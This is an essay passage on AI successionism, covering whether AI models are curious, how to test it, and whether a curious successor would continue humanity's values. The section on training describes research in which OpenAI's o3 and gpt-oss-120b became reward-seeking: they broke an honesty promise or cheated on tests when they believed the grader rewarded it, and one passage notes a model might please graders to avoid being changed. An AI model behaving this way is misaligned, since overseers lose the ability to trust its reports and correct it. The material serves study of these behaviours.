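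At the launch, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, put the gap down partly to the models' poor strategies for exploring and for revising their hypotheses. Most of that gap closed within six months, as these scores from ARC Prize's *Results* show:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
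| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

The highest scores depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, ARC Prize put its score at 70.3 percent, as reported in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

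ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for the previous model. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup at its highest reasoning effort and 17.5 percent at a low one. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every effort level, including none. Much of its apparent weakness in exploring was therefore a weakness in remembering, as with the small model that Rentschler and Roberts trained on levers.

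GPT-6 Astra's methods look much like science. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the objects and rules in each game. When the testers also let it run its own code, it wrote new tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it observed.

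On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who completed it. The foundation had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

This is good evidence for the first step of the successionist claim, that advanced AIs will investigate the world. But the game worlds are small, and their rules never vary at random. Each level also has a definite goal, so a player knows when it has finished, which is rarely true in research.

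In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared language models with people at Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and earth to discover new ones. Most of the models did worse than people, and only OpenAI's o1 did better. The weaker models mainly tried combinations whose results they were unsure of, while people also considered which elements were likely to lead to further combinations. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and the result may not hold for them.

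The research group Epoch AI tested much newer models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65 percent on Epoch's tasks, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

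These results are compatible. In a game, the first attempt that works finishes the level, so there is no reason to look for another. A researcher whose first attempt works may still need a better answer, and a curious researcher would be more likely to notice. But Epoch's findings don't prove that the models lack curiosity. A curious person with poor judgement might also miss the key finding, and a model may stop early because its training rewarded finishing acceptable work quickly.

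### Exploring when nobody has asked

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is not evidence of a habit of exploring, because the scoring penalises that habit. A player who had worked out how to win but stayed to see what an odd-looking tile did would use more actions and score lower. An earlier preview version also ranked agents by levels completed and broke ties in favour of fewer actions, which encouraged them to win "with minimal exploration" (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025).

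The testers don't tell the models this, however, so a model with a strong habit of trying things out might have done so and lost points. GPT-6 Astra's economy is weak evidence that it has no such habit, or at least that the habit gives way to finishing a level. The evidence is weak because the developers may have trained the model to be economical in other tasks.

Replays don't show whether a player pressed a button to test a theory about how to win or just to see what would happen. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) therefore collects the thoughts people spoke aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, for comparison with public records of language models playing the same games. Spoken thoughts are imperfect evidence too, but they could show how often people explore without a plan.

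Giving a model no task is a more direct way to look for a habit. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) let six leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google run continuously, with a memory and the ability to respond to their own earlier output. Across 18 runs, some agents set themselves projects and worked through them over many cycles, others devised ways to study their own thinking, and the rest developed theories about what kind of thing they were. Some models followed the same pattern in every run.

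The models that built projects show that a model without instructions doesn't have to sit idle, and investigating one's own mind is a kind of inquiry. But there were only 18 runs, and language models are trained to produce something whenever they are called on. An agent that has to keep producing text with little else to look at will probably write about itself. The experiment would be a better test of curiosity if the agents had been placed in a large, strange environment that they were free to ignore.

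Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, described in the model's May 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), have a similar weakness. The testers let two copies of the model talk to each other with almost no instructions. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence, and many conversations moved on to gratitude and spiritual unity. When the testers offered the model a choice of tasks, it preferred open-ended ones, where it could do as it liked, to many others. This might be a taste for exploring, but a preference for freedom would produce the same choices. Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4 several times, and the other developers have replaced the models that Szeider tested.

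Haoyu Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground*, using an evaluation based on a psychological questionnaire about curiosity. The models showed a stronger thirst for knowledge than humans but tended to make conservative choices when the environment was uncertain. This caution complicates the case that the models are curious, since much of the purpose of curiosity is to explore uncertain environments.

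So the evidence for ability is strong and recent, but the evidence for a habit is thin and comes mostly from models no longer considered advanced. Researchers could run much better tests on current models fairly cheaply.

### What training has been shown to instill

Even a reliable habit of exploring wouldn't reveal what a model values. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to run right, which had earned the same reward in training as going after the coin.

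More worryingly, a language model could learn to work out what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

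Their method separates the two by changing what a model believes:

1. They make two copies of the same model.
2. They train each copy on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped.
3. They give both copies the same test and compare their behaviour.

Telling the model what the grader wants would work less well, because the model might not believe it or might recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

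In one test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in the same training run. These versions had no safety training, so they were not the ones the public used.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
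|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend held on average across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as using double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities, neither of them a grader, the models' behaviour changed little over the training run. So the late version had not just become more responsive to everything it read.

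Another of their experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. After training taught it to cheat on tests, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before the training.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo 3's training differed from o3's in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters. OpenAI has long since replaced o3, but Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at pursuing what an AI grader will regard highly.

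The variety of the training may be part of the explanation. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

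Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 kinds of task, and exploring further than necessary helps in 20 of them but wastes time in the other 80. Training will then strengthen a taste for exploring in the 20 and weaken it in the 80. Working out what the grader rewards, and doing it, helps in all 100. The taste for exploring would be much more likely to survive if the developer trained the model on only the 20.

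*Physics of RL* finds a similar result in an earlier toy model. Even if a model hardly ever reasons about reward before training, enough variety can make such reasoning dominant by the end. Each time this reasoning is ten times rarer at the start, the variety needed for it to become dominant grows by a roughly constant factor.

Varied training should also favor investigation, but only as a means to an end, since an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar environments needs to find out how they work. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training might favor about equally, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

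Højmark and colleagues' test also doesn't show that a model values reward for its own sake. They point out that a model might please its grader only to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding being changed. In principle, that other goal could be discovery. The experiment does show that training can produce a model whose good behaviour depends on what it thinks will be rewarded. A model that investigated because it believed graders liked thoroughness would look curious for as long as it held that belief, but it might stop investigating in another galaxy, where nobody would be grading it.

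### Why talk of wonder is weak evidence

Many chatbots will say they find black holes fascinating. Training on human writing would be enough to produce such statements, since people who write about black holes usually find them fascinating. Later training may make them more common, because users tend to like enthusiastic answers. A chatbot would therefore express wonder whether or not it valued discovery.

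Suppose a model that valued discovery would express wonder 95 percent of the time when asked about the stars, and one that didn't would do so 90 percent of the time. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that a model valued discovery should raise that estimate to only about 10.5 percent after it expressed wonder. The percentages are invented, but the estimate would rise about as little for any two rates in a similar ratio.

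A small experiment shows how easily such talk can change. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, answer 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 by any standard it chose. Zhong ran the experiment 60 times, starting with the same model and giving the prompts in the same order each time.

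The 60 runs produced models with different personalities. Some said they loved the universe, some described bliss, one was a Party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. Before the training, the model always denied having feelings. Afterwards, many versions claimed to have them, although Zhong noticed that many of these answered yes to any question.

Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model this small may be far easier to sway than a large one. Still, nobody had set out to make a model that loved the universe, and the models that expressed that love had the same origin as the Party loyalist. If small accidents of training can decide whether a model talks like an astronomer or an official, we can infer little from how it talks about whether a more capable machine would study the universe.

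### A better experiment

A stronger test would require the model to give something up to make a discovery. Experimenters could build a game in which the model earns points, and first check that points affect its choices by seeing whether it takes a longer route to earn more. In the last round, they could offer it looks into a sealed room in exchange for a few points each. They would tell the model that nothing in the room could affect its score and that they would erase its memory of the game afterwards. A model that acts only to earn points should refuse, because the information is useless to it.

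A model might still pay for the wrong reason, so the test needs variations. In one, the room would contain a pattern that the model could gradually learn. In another, it would show only random noise, like the noisy TV that trapped earlier agents. The experimenters could also borrow Højmark and colleagues' method and train two copies of the model on invented documents, so that one copy believed its grader rewarded exploring and the other believed its grader rewarded only points. Different motives should then produce different choices:

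| What the model cares about | Pattern, grader rewards points | Pattern, grader rewards exploring | Noise, grader rewards points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery for its own sake | Pays | Pays | Soon stops |
| Points | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The grader's approval | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Anything new | Pays | Pays | Keeps paying |

The experimenters could measure how strong the motive was by increasing the number of points the model had to give up. A model that gave up 1 point out of 100 but never 2 would have very little interest in the room, and might ignore it as soon as anything else was at stake.

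Such a result would be much stronger evidence than a model's words. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 percent of models that valued discovery would give something up for the useless pattern whatever their grader rewarded, and that only 5 percent of other models would. Seeing a model do this should then raise a 10 percent belief that it values discovery to about 57 percent. The 5 percent might be too low, because a model trained on human writing has read many stories in which somebody opens the forbidden door, and it might be imitating them. The experimenters would need to test many different settings, including some that looked nothing like a story.

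They could also repeat the test at several stages of training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. If curiosity mainly helps machines that can't yet plan well, a model should give up less for useless knowledge as its planning improves. If it gave up as much or more, that would be the first good experimental sign that a machine can stay curious when it no longer needs to be.

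## Whether a curious successor would continue what was best in humanity

Suppose experiments like these supported the successionists, and machines turned out to want to understand the universe for its own sake, kept that motive however often they rewrote themselves, and carried it to other star systems. People could still disagree about whether the machines were continuing anything of humanity's, because "continuing" can mean several things.

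### Four readings of "continuing"

Someone who says that AIs will carry on the human project might mean that:

1. They descend from us. Humans made them, or made the machines that made them.
2. They use our knowledge and add to it.
3. They share our motive, and want to find things out for the same kind of reason that people do.
4. We would endorse them on reflection, if we knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them carefully.

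Suppose a laboratory trains a machine on the world's scientific papers and rewards it for understanding physics. The machine takes control and humanity dies out. Over the next 10,000 years, the machine develops a single theory of physics that correctly predicts the result of every experiment it can think of. It never feels anything, and it deletes everything it knew about people because none of that helped with physics.

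The table compares this physics machine with two earlier examples, the machine that cares only about roof tiles and the alien explorers who have never heard of humans.

| Reading | Physics machine | Tile-maker | Alien explorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowledge | Yes, for physics | Yes, for whatever helps with tiles | No |
| Motive | Yes, unless wanting has to involve feeling | No | Yes |
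| Endorsement | Doubtful | No | Possibly |

Descent alone means very little, since a virus that escaped from a laboratory could descend from us too. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) reports that Moravec hoped for more and looked forward to machines that would make us proud "when they refer to themselves as our descendants". The physics machine couldn't refer to itself that way, because it no longer knows that we existed.

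The successor's use of human knowledge is also a weaker connection to humanity than it may seem. People divide the hour into sixty minutes because the Babylonians counted in sixties, but using a clock does not continue Babylonian civilisation. A machine that can complete physics could probably have worked out Newton's laws quickly by itself, so human science may have saved it very little time. It also kept only the human knowledge it could use, and none of our languages, histories or recipes.

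A shared motive is closer to what successionists have in mind, but the alien explorers have that too. To continue our curiosity, the successors would have to be curious because we were, as a student can pick up an interest in beetles from a teacher. The physics machine may meet even this condition, if its builders chose its reward because they cared about understanding. But its curiosity is much narrower than theirs. People are far more often curious about each other, and spend more time on gossip, novels and the news than on physics.

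None of these three connections makes a successor good. Humans could pass on cruelty in the same ways, which is why Patel worried about future humans with bad values. Only endorsement depends on whether the result is worth having. Nobody can complete the full process of reflection, and two people who could might still disagree, but people can make rough guesses. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone, many people would probably rather leave a physics machine behind than nothing, but far fewer would choose it over the people now alive.

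### Whether curiosity was the best of it

In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton said that the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". He described this light as our understanding, intelligence and consciousness, as if the three always came together. The physics machine has understanding and intelligence but not consciousness, so it carries on only part of what he wants to preserve.

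Other lists of what people value are much longer. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, and the online forum LessWrong reproduces his list on its page about the complexity of human values. The list includes truth, knowledge, understanding, wisdom, and "adventure and novelty", but also pleasure, beauty, love, friendship, justice, freedom, peace and a good reputation, and it ends with "etc." Curiosity itself isn't on the list, perhaps because people value it mainly for the understanding and adventure it leads to.

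Curiosity can also be terrible without other values to restrain it. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama to learn how the disease progressed. The researchers were curious and patient, but hardly anyone would call their study an example of what was best in humanity.

### Losing a single value

Yudkowsky thinks that even a successor with almost all human values could produce a worthless future. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including people's standards for revising their morality. He gives three examples of minds that lack just one thing:

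- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values enjoyable feelings, but not what the feelings are about, keeps feeling that it has made an important discovery when it hasn't.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

The mind that makes discoveries nobody enjoys is much like the physics machine. Yudkowsky isn't sure whether such a mind is possible, but he thinks a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be".

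A curious successor would at least avoid replaying one experience forever, because it would soon stop learning from it. If it cared about the truth, it would also avoid false feelings of discovery. But curiosity wouldn't make it conscious. So if Yudkowsky is right, a good future may well need something like curiosity, but a future full of curious machines could still be worthless.

LessWrong compares this fragility to a phone number. Someone who dials nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90 percent similar to their friend. The comparison works only if the goods in a future multiply instead of adding up. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses value as a product of factors. Suppose a future has ten important qualities, each scored from 0 to 1:

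| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Multiplying values together seems plausible for consciousness, since many people think that nothing can go well or badly in a world where nobody feels anything. It seems wrong for humour, because a galaxy full of happy, affectionate and inquisitive beings who never laughed would be missing something but would hardly be worthless. Yudkowsky allows for this. He claims only that more than one value is so important that losing it would ruin everything, and he doesn't establish which ones. He also says that he is mostly stating a conclusion here, and that most of the argument is in his earlier posts.

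People can live well without some of the goods on Frankena's list. A hermit, for example, gives up friendship and may not regret it, but doesn't stop other people from having friends. If a machine that didn't value friendship rebuilt a whole galaxy to suit its goals, there might be nobody left to form friendships.

### Alexander's conditions

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) considers which qualities he would want in a successor. He begins with two stories. In the optimistic one, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams live alongside humans for a while and then colonise the galaxy. They remember us fondly, discuss scientific and philosophical questions too deep for us to follow, and build monuments to the great robots of the past. In the pessimistic one, a machine that wants only paperclips kills everyone. It does science only to improve its paperclip technology, and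 it erases all records of human history because they are made of usable atoms.

Alexander expects something between the two stories, and whether he would call it "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depends on which parts of each come true. The physics machine mixes the two stories. It does science for its own sake, as in the optimistic one, but has also wiped out every trace of us.

His first concern is that consciousness could disappear forever, which he thinks might be a total loss. If we are lucky, he writes, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will have it. But perhaps only a small range of useful minds are conscious, and the successors might not be among them.

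He would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly separate individuals. He isn't sure whether many copies of a model working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* argues that people are too quick to reject hive minds, and that humans who joined their minds together could flourish. Those humans might be happy, but a hive mind could be worse at inquiry. Scientists catch each other's mistakes partly because they think differently, whereas a million copies of one mind would tend to share blind spots.

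Alexander notes that any goal will lead to some inquiry, since even a machine built to make paperclips has to study physics. Art and music are less secure, because they may come mostly from people's drive to impress each other, or be accidental by-products of how human brains work, and ruthless optimisation for a single goal could remove them. A machine's progress in physics is therefore weak evidence that something human has continued, because almost any powerful machine would pursue physics a long way. A machine that wanted to know why people wrote sonnets would have kept more of our curiosity than one that only studied physics.

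Some people hope to avoid these problems by becoming the successors themselves, as posthumans whom Torres calls "extensions of us". Alexander is confident that humans and AIs will not merge by default. He argues that merging could be possible and still be a terrible idea, like having surgeons implant swords in people's arms. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects mixtures of human and AI to fall behind pure AIs likewise, so people who merged might keep their curiosity but would not be in charge.

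### Whether successors could have higher values than ours

Successionists can reply that these conditions are too human. Faggella told his New York audience that it would be silly to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", Vox reported. He set out his own standard for an earlier symposium. According to an excerpt published by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create a mind with such power and wisdom that you would "gladly prefer" to let it decide, in humanity's place, how life develops from then on.

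The cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, has a similar view. In *Martin Rees*, Faggella reports that Rees thinks the real tragedy would be squandering the chance of a vastly more diverse future, not losing our species. But the episode's title makes stepping aside conditional on the successors being conscious, and Faggella also wants to preserve consciousness. The physics machine would therefore fail by both men's standards however much it discovered, even though they are sympathetic to succession.

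In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some beings might deserve priority over us, as we do over frogs. The simplest way for a successor to deserve it would be to have much more of something that already counts morally. If pleasure and pain are what matter, a machine that could feel vastly more pleasure than a person might deserve much more weight. Anyone who finds this conclusion unacceptable has a reason to doubt that moral importance rises with the amount of pleasure a being can feel.

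Values that humans can't understand at all are harder to defend. If a successor is better by a standard that people share, such as happiness or wisdom, people are still judging it by human values. But without a shared standard, they have no more reason to give way to it than to the tile-maker, which could also claim that humans fail to appreciate tiles. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, makes a related point about changing ourselves. He thinks the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that it is better than being human as we now are, and he questions whether it would be.

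The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel goes further in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, taking it as an axiom that we should give moral worth to the future only if we can recognise it as human. He asks what murder could mean to a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself. The question is fair, but it shows that some moral rules would need changing, not that such minds would have no worth. People can already tell, or at least reasonably suspect, that an octopus is in pain, although its life is very unlike theirs. Yudkowsky likewise has no objection to a civilisation of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, and says this is what the future looks like "if things go right".

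### Building the values in

In *The Value Loading Problem*, an essay for the website Edge, Yudkowsky (2015) takes a position between Hoel's view and Faggella's optimism. He argues that a non-human successor could be good, but only if somebody builds it to be. He compares two futures a hundred million years from now. In one, marvellously strange intelligences live together across many galaxies, and most are happy most of the time. In the other, most of the available matter has become paperclips.

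Almost everyone prefers the first future, but an AI might not. Yudkowsky relies on David Hume's observation that facts about how the world is don't by themselves establish how it ought to be. An AI needs beliefs to predict what each action will lead to, and preferences to rank the results. For any mind that ranks the civilisation above the paperclips, one can describe a slightly different mind with the same beliefs and the opposite ranking. The physics machine could have learned exactly how human brains produce love and grief before it deleted the files, and that knowledge would not have made it care.

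Yudkowsky doesn't think AI should be humanity's slave forever. He thinks people who want a diverse civilisation may have to give the first sufficiently advanced AI goals that it can best achieve by creating such a civilisation, and he expects this to be difficult. An AI trained on pictures of happy, smiling people might at first make people smile, but later fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Similarly, an AI trained on examples of great discoveries could fill the universe with easily solved puzzles.

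Alexander reaches a similar conclusion. He writes that the AIs to which he would be comfortable ceding the future "won't appear by default", and that making them would take the same kind of work as making AIs that people could trust with decisions about humanity's fate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested to Faggella that AI could be a set of tools that help us think more clearly. In Faggella's summary in *Joe Carlsmith*, the worthy successor would be the wiser civilisation that resulted, rather than a separate being.

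An essay from Forethought is more favourable to handing control to AIs that reflect on morality and pursue the good. It answers the worry that the result might be alien to human values in four ways. The future will probably be far from ideal anyway, so AIs only have to do better than the alternative. Human values will also change dramatically over long periods even if humans stay in charge. On many philosophical views, the objective good is what we would want if we reflected ideally, so good AIs would be pursuing something we would endorse. And people could make a deal to have present human values govern the space around us, while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible.

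The deal is the most interesting of these because the AIs would give up so little. Billions of galaxies are still within reach, so humanity could keep the whole Milky Way and leave the successors more than 99.9999 percent of them. Successionists who care about exploration would get nearly everything they want without replacing anybody. However, once the AIs were much more powerful than us, they would keep the deal only if they wanted to. Human values will change in any case, but that doesn't make every change equally acceptable. People who lose control to a machine may not have taken part in the change, unlike people who change their minds after an argument.

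### The people already alive

Even if a successor passed every test so far, people would have no right to kill anyone to make room for it. A couple who could have an unusually brilliant and happy child would not be entitled to murder the man next door for his house. Alexander makes this point with an alien fleet that plans to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. He bets that even Larry Page, who called Musk a speciesist, would want humans to fight back. Alexander doesn't think this is prejudice, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. The aliens would be violating the basic rights to life, liberty and property.

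The objection is weaker if nobody uses force. In Alexander's optimistic story, humans either stay on Earth or die out without anyone killing them, perhaps because they prefer robots to each other. He says he would be most willing to accept being replaced by AIs that didn't want to do it by force.

People can also lose control of their future without losing their lives. Teslo complains that even optimistic visions of life after advanced AI leave little room for human self-determination. The public seems to want to keep control. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) describes handing control to an all-powerful AI as extremely unpopular, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just denied that he or the company supports it, but Williams doubts his denial.

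One difficulty with Faggella's standard is that it depends on who "you" are. If everyone has to gladly prefer the successor, one person could block it, but if only its builders have to, they would be deciding for eight billion others. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Jacobin that people with views like Sutton's and Page's are "playing dice with humanity's future", and that he thinks this should be a crime.

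One successionist reply is that a mind's value doesn't depend on what it is made of. In the Wall Street Journal essay excerpted by Slashdot, the Cheerful Apocalyptics hold that biological consciousness is worth no more than the digital consciousness of the future. Many of their critics could agree and still object, because equal worth doesn't make people interchangeable. Identical twins have equal worth, but one twin's survival wouldn't justify killing the other.

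Another reply is that no great change in history, including the Industrial Revolution, had everyone's consent, and future people can't vote on anything. So it would be unreasonable to demand unanimity for every change. But dying without having agreed to it is a much greater loss than having to live near a railway.

Successionists could also argue that if the successors' civilisation would contain trillions of times more happiness and knowledge than ours, delaying it to protect eight billion people would be an enormous waste. But a delay would lose little. The region that machines could still reach extends about 16 billion light years, and the expansion of the universe shrinks that distance by about one light year per year, so the region's volume falls by about one part in 5 billion each year. If humanity spent 1,000 years working out what kind of successor it wanted, or whether it wanted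 one, about one part in 5 million of that volume would move out of reach.

A successionist might answer that humanity could destroy itself in those 1,000 years and leave no successor. Even a 1 percent chance of this would mean an expected loss about 50,000 times larger than the loss from waiting. This is a serious argument for reducing such dangers, but it supports a quick succession only if hurrying doesn't create an equally large danger. If hurrying made a laboratory 1 percentage point more likely to build something like the tile-maker, the expected loss would be just as large.

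## The charge that successionists project themselves onto machines

Most people who expect curious machines are very curious themselves, and their critics accuse them of projection, which means attributing one's own motives to another mind without independent evidence that it has them. According to the critics, people who love discovery try to imagine a mind far better than their own, imagine one that loves discovery too, and take the resemblance as evidence that a superior mind would really be like that.

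*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026), a paper on designing chatbots, opens with David Hume's eighteenth-century remark that there is "a universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares list traits that people have told them any superintelligence would surely have, including empathy, a love of novelty, a sense of beauty and a concern for fairness. The people making these arguments admire all of these traits. Hardly anyone makes the same argument for less admired traits, such as a love of gossip, though gossip is useful to humans too.

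People also like seeing curiosity in other creatures. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the kinship someone may feel while watching a raccoon fiddle with a sealed container in the trash. A person who pictures an AI studying distant galaxies may feel the same kinship and mistake it for a reason to think such an AI is likely.

### Schmidhuber's plan to retire

The life story Schmidhuber told in a 2024 talk fits the charge unusually well. As a teenager in the 1970s, he wanted to be a physicist like Einstein and solve the mysteries of the universe. He then decided that he wasn't very smart, but might be smart enough to build an artificial scientist that could solve everything he couldn't, "such that I can retire". His mother told him he was crazy, and so did his fellow students in the 1980s, but he said in the talk that it was all going according to plan.

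So the machine Schmidhuber predicts would do the job he once wanted. Some of his forecasts match his interests even more closely. When an audience member asked how he would like to be remembered, he said that AI historians would want to know exactly when each result was published and who had contributed to it. Future machines may care about publication dates, though few humans do. Schmidhuber himself has spent years arguing in public about who published what first, and earlier in the same talk he had traced the G, the P and the T in ChatGPT to his group's work around 1991.

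All this makes it plausible that Schmidhuber is projecting himself onto machines. He also wanted an artificial scientist well before he had an algorithm for one; his first curious agents date from 1990. But a woman who became a heart surgeon because her father died of a heart attack may still be right about her patients' chances. Schmidhuber's love of science could make him overestimate curious machines, but it also led him to work on them for decades, and he knows more about building them than almost anyone.

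His life story is a reason to give his confidence less weight. If he would have predicted curious machines whether or not they were coming, his prediction isn't evidence that they are. But his life story isn't evidence that he is wrong either, and it doesn't make his arguments any better or worse.

### Two mistakes about motives

"Projection" can cover two mistakes. One is to assume that a machine has a human motive. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with old pulp magazine covers on which bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women. They guess that the illustrators put themselves in the alien's place, found the woman attractive, and never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive too.

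The other mistake is to assume that a useful behaviour requires the motive that produces it in humans. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because machines lacked intuition and imagination. Seven years later the computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and found its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

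Kasparov reasoned that a machine without human imagination couldn't play great chess. Someone who sees an AI explore brilliantly and concludes that it must be curious makes much the same assumption, that the behaviour never occurs without the human motive. Yudkowsky and Soares call these two sides of the same fallacy.

Different evidence corrects each of these mistakes. A single machine that explores well by calculating the value of information refutes the claim that exploring requires curiosity. But no number of such machines can show that another machine isn't curious. Researchers have to study that machine to find out. Deep Blue had no passion for chess, but nobody had tried to give it any, whereas Schmidhuber has been trying to give machines curiosity since 1990.

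### Kulveit on why successionism spreads

Successionists might also hold their view because it is comforting. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) looks at successionism as a set of ideas competing to spread from mind to mind. He thinks most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic arguments that it could end in disaster but carry on anyway, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to be the hero of their own story.

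Kulveit adds other sources of tension. People find obsolescence sad and extinction dreadful to think about, and they like to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from centuries of experience that technology makes life better. He therefore expects people to be drawn to any story in which AI builders are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Successionism is one such story, though he thinks it is less common than others, such as the belief that it's better if the good guys build advanced AI first.

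Kulveit finds the ingredients in existing writing, including Moravec's description of future machines as "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form". He doesn't list the hope that machines will be curious, but it would fit his theory well. He expects people to grieve for human intellectual achievement, among other things, and that grief would be easier to bear if someone continued the research.

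Kulveit asks why these ideas might spread, not whether they are true. He does say he believes they are "both false and dangerous", but he leaves his counterarguments to an appendix. Several commenters objected that explaining why a belief spreads doesn't refute it. One pointed out that the explanation leaves open whether humans are the best long-term stewards of value. Another argued that explaining beliefs only by the tension they relieve would undermine almost all beliefs. This commenter mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that fear of AI appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have a secret, high-stakes insight.

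The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar point in a comment on Kulveit's post. He thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. One reader wondered whether a very high estimate of the risk might be the comfortable belief, since someone who already expects the worst isn't hurt much by more bad news and doesn't have to feel that everything depends on their own efforts.

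Another commenter accused Kulveit of a similar projection, "typical-minding", which means assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. The commenter thought most successionists take progress for granted and never feel the fear or sadness that their beliefs supposedly relieve.

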